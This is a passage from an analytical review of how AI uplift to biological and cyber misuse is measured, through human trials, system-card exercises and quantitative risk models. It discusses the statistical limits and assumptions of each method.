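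However, hands-on skill cannot be the whole explanation. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of novices managed it without AI. Far fewer succeeded at assembling DNA, which depended heavily on analysing sequences and choosing the right materials. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and so warns against relying on inexperience for protection. The results for growing cells fit that warning, although the trial did not require novices to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

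Another reason is that the AI was often wrong. People with AI requested materials for the DNA task sooner than the internet group, but they did not request the correct ones any sooner. Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reread participants' conversations and found that models had recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method of joining them. A newer model that gives better advice could therefore produce more uplift even if novices' hands-on skill stayed the same.

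Participants may also have used AI poorly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model diagnose a failed experiment. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that novices scored lower than AI alone because they used it poorly. But heavier users at Active Site were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so using AI more would probably not have helped much by itself. Like the beginners on hacking forums, participants may not have known what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer.

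The two studies also measured different outcomes. A written test gives credit for each correct answer, while the laboratory workflow required success at every stage. If a person has a 70% chance of getting each of ten steps right, the chance of finishing is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. If AI raises the chance to 75% per step, a written test would show a gain of only 5 percentage points, but the chance of finishing would double to 5.6%. A laboratory trial with 76 people in each group would probably be too small to detect that doubling.

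### Developers' own trials

AI companies run smaller human trials before releasing a model, and some report them in its system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and safety tests. Most of these trials test planning, which is quicker and safer to study than laboratory work.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a full protocol for producing a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly fewer than six people with only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best had two critical failures.

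That is uplift in planning, but it may not make success more likely, because a protocol with four fatal errors fails just as one with eight does. It could still help an expert who can find and fix the remaining errors. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

The groups were too small for precise comparisons between models. People using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The newer model may have been no worse, because the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

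A later exercise tested whether AI can replace specialist knowledge. For the Claude Mythos 5 system card in June 2026, Anthropic paired six biologists, three of them plant disease specialists, with experts in using AI and asked each pair to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist beat all three pairs with one. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

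Six teams are too few to establish that. If specialist knowledge made no difference, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five, so the result is consistent with Anthropic's view. But the same result could easily occur if specialists had a moderate advantage. In September, Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams, and the specialists did slightly better. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

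Every team in both exercises had AI, so neither exercise measured uplift directly. Graders of the June exercise estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, instead of 16 hours. In September, seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. Both results are opinions about what would have happened without AI. Having a few teams work without it would have allowed a direct comparison.

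In a separate part of the June tests, five teams of non-experts used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic attack. They reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the work, but every plan had critical gaps.

Other tests don't involve novices. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had made a common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient by suggesting changes over several rounds of experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a newer test of how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra can do on its own in a simulation. Both tests can reveal abilities that might help an expert, but neither measures how much a novice could achieve with the model.

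Nobody appears to have repeated the Active Site trial with models from 2026. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, and developers released four leading models while it was under way. The most realistic evidence on novices in the laboratory therefore comes from models that are now more than a year old.

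## Models that turn benchmark scores into estimates of harm

Trials measure how much AI helps with a task, but not how many people will use that help to commit crimes or how much their victims will lose. Quantitative risk models combine all three quantities in one calculation, using expert judgement for whatever nobody has measured. A team led by SaferAI, a research organisation that works on managing AI risks, built nine such models for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

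### Four quantities

Each risk model estimates the harm that one type of attack causes in a year:

annual harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per successful attack

Suppose AI increases these four quantities by 20%, 30%, 15% and 10%. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Without AI | Increase | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 20% | 1,200 |
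| Attacks per attacker per year | 10 | 30% | 13 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 15% | 5.75% |
| Harm per successful attack | $20,000 | 10% | $22,000 |
| Annual harm | $10 million | 97% | $19.7 million |

No single increase is above 30%, but harm nearly doubles because the increases multiply: 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.15 × 1.1 ≈ 1.97.

Hacking benchmarks give some indication of the chance of success, but no benchmark measures how many people will turn to crime because AI has made it easier. If AI draws in no new attackers, the number stays at 1,000 and harm is 1.64 times what it would be without AI. If the number of attackers doubles, harm is 3.29 times what it would be without AI. An analyst who knew the other three quantities exactly would still not know whether AI had added $6 million or $23 million in harm.

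### Nine scenarios and a baseline

The SaferAI team combined types of attacker, target and method, and chose nine combinations to model:

| Attacker | Attacks modelled |
|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing, then altering a real invoice |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft using bought passwords; phishing for passwords to sell |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Denial of service; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
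| Leading hacking unit, such as Russia's Sandworm | Sabotage of a mid-sized electricity company; sabotage of a large one |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons maker |

For each scenario, the team first estimated a baseline, the annual harm if AI gave attackers no significant help. Estimating the baseline for ransomware against small firms required many assumptions. The team guessed that 700 criminal groups and individuals rent ransomware from its developers. It assumed that 200 of these are ten-person groups, that 40% of the groups attack firms of that size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the remainder get in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. The team's best guess was that each group makes 200 attempts a year.

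To estimate the chance of success, the team divided the attack into steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and assumed an attacker must succeed at all of them. The chance is 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining higher access rights and 65% for moving through the network. Multiplying these by the chances for the other steps gives 6.4% for the whole attack. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000, made up of $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000, which assumes 30% of victims pay $550,000. The baseline is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

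### From a benchmark task to an estimate

The team used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of 40 hacking exercises, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve each one. BountyBench uses flaws in real software that people had reported to bug bounty programmes. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the team had an AI model rank the tasks and a human expert check part of the ranking.

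Experts then imagined an AI system that reliably solves every task up to a certain difficulty but usually fails at harder ones. They estimated, for example, the chance that a ransomware gang with full access to this system would get into a small firm's network. Repeating the estimate for systems that can solve harder tasks links each level of benchmark performance to a chance of success.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached agreed to join a Delphi study, in which people make estimates alone, discuss their reasons and then revise their numbers. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The ransomware model alone required estimates of ten quantities at five levels of difficulty.

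Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, because gathering their estimates takes weeks or months. For the other scenarios, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst and an AI security researcher, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The human experts' estimates depended heavily on questions that have little to do with hacking skill. In their discussion, some doubted that AI would create many new ransomware gangs, because they thought the hardest part was getting other criminals to accept a newcomer. The ransomware group LockBit, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone using old ransomware code. The experts also disagreed about whether gangs would want to carry out many more attacks, since this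 might attract the police.

Applying the estimates to a real AI system requires another assumption, because AI systems don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best system the team knew of on BountyBench had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st counting from the easiest. The team added these ranks to get 113, noted that the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones.

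### Carrying uncertainty through

In the invented example, suppose each increase could be anywhere from zero to twice the estimate. Multiplying the lowest values together gives no increase in harm, and multiplying the highest gives 3.5 times as much harm. But all four quantities are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so this range overstates the analyst's uncertainty.

Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by drawing a random value for each quantity from its plausible range, multiplying the values, and repeating this many times. The SaferAI team ran 100,000 draws for the ransomware model. In each draw, it took every value from the same expert, so that one person's optimism or pessimism carried through the whole calculation. This gave the team a distribution of possible annual harm, with an average and a range.

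### Results

The team ran each risk model with the best AI of October 2025 and with a hypothetical system that solves every task in both benchmarks. The October 2025 AI increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing, and the hypothetical system increased it further. These results are weak evidence that AI helps with most kinds of cybercrime, because the team deliberately left out scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference.

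The ranges are very wide. For ransomware against small firms, the simulated experts' answers imply these annual losses:

| AI available to attackers | Most likely | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $103 million | $9 million to $1.7 billion |
| Solves every benchmark task | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The $103 million figure is the peak of a lopsided distribution, while the $102 million baseline is a product of best guesses. The two are not comparable, so their closeness does not mean that AI had no effect.

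No single quantity accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. The number of attacks per attacker was never the largest factor, partly because the simulated experts predicted that more attacks would attract more police attention. This is hard to reconcile with the NCSC's more recent account, in which AI agents mainly make attacks faster and cheaper.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the October 2025 AI appeared to reduce harm. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower an average by itself. The risk models calculate the average of quantities such as the number of attackers as

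average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the most likely number of attackers is 10 and the range is 1 to 40, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely number but narrows the range to 5 to 15, the average falls to 10 and the estimated harm drops by 26%. The apparent reductions are therefore poor evidence that AI hinders these attackers.

### Human and simulated experts

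The simulated experts closely matched the human experts on the chance of success at each step, with an average difference of 6% and a maximum of 15%. The two groups differed much more on open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the quantities together widened these gaps, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were in some cases more than ten times the simulated ones.

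This makes the results for the other eight scenarios hard to interpret. If simulated experts are always too cautious, AI's effect could be much larger than the team reported. But the human experts could also be wrong, since nobody knows the true values. One of them gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently by mistake. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable system, contrary to their instructions.

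Murray and colleagues also secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities to test how carefully a human reviewer would check a baseline, and the reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer checking figures about ordinary cybercrime and does not show that experts can predict the effects of AI.

### What the risk models leave out

The SaferAI team found no suitable benchmark for social engineering, the manipulation of people into revealing information or sending money, so it used Cybench and BountyBench instead. The largest increase it reported, in amateur phishing, therefore came from simulated experts' guesses about how an AI system's hacking ability would affect its ability to deceive people. The team also used Cybench's code-breaking exercises to estimate ransom payments, though it acknowledged that payments probably have little to do with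 either benchmark.

The risk models also assume that defenders do not respond to AI and that attackers have full access to it, with no effective safeguards. Both assumptions tend to make the estimates too high. Other omissions, such as entirely new kinds of attack and rare disasters that cause enormous losses, could make them too low. The team recommends against using its exact figures to make decisions.

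Saturation also limits how long such estimates remain useful, because the risk model gives the same estimate for every AI system that solves all the benchmark tasks. The "best AI" in these results is more than a year old, and AISI's later tests show that AI hacking ability has grown rapidly since then.

### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using similar methods to decide when an AI system is too dangerous. They object that AI companies' safety frameworks rely on undefined words such as "meaningful" and usually classify a system as above or below a threshold without giving probabilities. The company Magic is an exception to the vague wording, since its criteria include a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws.

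Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has a probability that depends on the variables pointing to it. The SaferAI models are simple Bayesian networks that use benchmark scores to estimate annual losses. Jackson and colleagues would include a wider range of evidence, such as attempts to break safeguards and reports of real attacks, and calculate the probability that the risk has become intolerable.

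New evidence changes the probabilities through Bayes' rule. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that AI has made phishing dangerously effective. A new AI system then passes a persuasion test. The experts believe it would pass 80% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it were not. The updated probability is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40%

If they had thought the system would pass 60% of the time even without the danger, the same test result would raise the probability only to 25%. Although the calculation is exact, its result depends on probabilities that people estimate by judgement.

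Jackson and colleagues sketch an example network for phishing, in which AI's writing ability and email filtering both affect whether an employee opens a malicious message. The strength of defences can vary in this network, whereas the SaferAI models assume a fixed level for each type of target. But the sketch does not produce an estimate of risk, so nobody can yet compare its accuracy with that of the SaferAI models.

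A misleading trend can also bias a Bayesian network. Jackson and colleagues cite Anti-Phishing Working Group figures showing that phishing attacks rose 311% between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, and they suggest using historical data on volume in the network. But the working group counted more than 4.7 million attacks in 2022, or about 1.2 million a quarter, compared with 1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025, so the rise had already happened by the year ChatGPT came out. A network built on the assumption that AI caused the rise would overestimate the risk, even if its probabilities were calculated correctly.

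### Opinions and assumptions

One objection is that these methods use opinion in place of missing data. The SaferAI team accepts that no objective data connects benchmark scores to the quantities in its models. Precise-looking results could also give readers too much confidence, especially if they see the most likely figure without the range.

The team defends its use of specific numbers by arguing that they help experts find exactly where they disagree. The ransomware baseline supports this. Estimates of the share of attacks that involve both encryption and data theft varied, and the team chose 40%. One security company had found data theft in 96% of its ransomware cases, and using that figure would have more than doubled the number of groups and the baseline harm. A reader can see this choice and recalculate the result, but can't tell from a chart of benchmark scores and crime what its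 author assumes about attackers.

Stating assumptions openly makes them easier to correct but no more likely to be right. The SaferAI models help identify which unknowns matter most, but their dollar figures are too uncertain to show how much harm AI has caused.

### Using trial results

Results from uplift trials could replace some of the experts' guesses, but none of the three papers puts a trial result into a cyber risk model. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks because trials are expensive and quickly go out of date, and the SaferAI team adds that nobody could run a realistic trial with a state's best hackers. Murray and colleagues cite a related exercise in biology, in which Halstead and Righetti estimated how much the uplift measured in a hypothetical trial would increase the chance of a deliberately caused epidemic.

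Converting a trial result into a model input is not straightforward. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 65% of people with an AI agent got into the internal network, compared with 15% of those without one, or 4.3 times the rate. The closest step in the ransomware model is moving through the network, which already has a 65% chance of success. Multiplying that by 4.3 gives about 280%, which is impossible.

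An analyst could instead apply the trial's change in odds. The volunteers' odds of success were about 10.5 times as high with AI, and the same change would raise the gang's chance of success at this step from 65% to about 95%. This assumes that AI helps an experienced gang as much as it helped the volunteers. If nothing else changed, the chance of completing the whole attack would rise from 6.4% to 9.4%, an increase of 46%. The trial would narrow the range of reasonable guesses for this one step, but experts would still have to judge how well its results apply to real gangs.

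### Checking the estimates against incidents

Researchers could test the baseline against incident data from before AI became widespread, and the predictions against later data. The SaferAI team made a rough check of its ransomware baseline, in which ten groups collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaling this up to the roughly 3,000 people the team assumed were working with ransomware developers gives $600 million, reasonably close to Chainalysis's estimate of $813 million for 2024. However, the number of people is a guess, and the check leaves out recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the harm in the model.

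Murray and colleagues suggest testing a risk model's predictions against consistent yearly figures. If the model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the figures show no change, that is strong evidence against the model. None of the three papers includes such a test.

The predictions assume that every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. Suppose AI multiplies harm by 1.97, as in the invented example, but the attackers responsible for 70% of the harm have not adopted it. Total harm would then rise by only 29% (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.97 = 1.29). A smaller rise than predicted could therefore mean that the estimate was wrong or that adoption was slow, so testing the estimate would require separate data on adoption.

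The scenarios are also too narrow to compare with national totals. The ransomware baseline implies 128 successful attacks a year, while the security company Securin counted 7,061 ransomware victims for its 2025 report. Even if attacks in this scenario doubled, that total would rise by less than 2%. To let analysts count only the attacks that fit the scenario, investigators would need to record each victim's size, how the attackers got in and whether they both stole and encrypted data.

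Even with a perfect count, the predicted ranges may be too wide to be proved wrong. Annual losses between $9 million and $1.7 billion would be consistent with the ransomware estimate for October 2025. Narrower forecasts would be easier to test, especially if experts made many of them in advance, because about 90% of their 90% ranges should then contain the true value.

Jackson and colleagues propose testing whether a network given only earlier data predicts later incidents, such as the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code. That campaign is no longer a fair test for anyone who knows about it, because they could design the network to fit it. A single future attack would also be weak evidence of the network's accuracy, because an event with a 20% probability should still happen one time in five.
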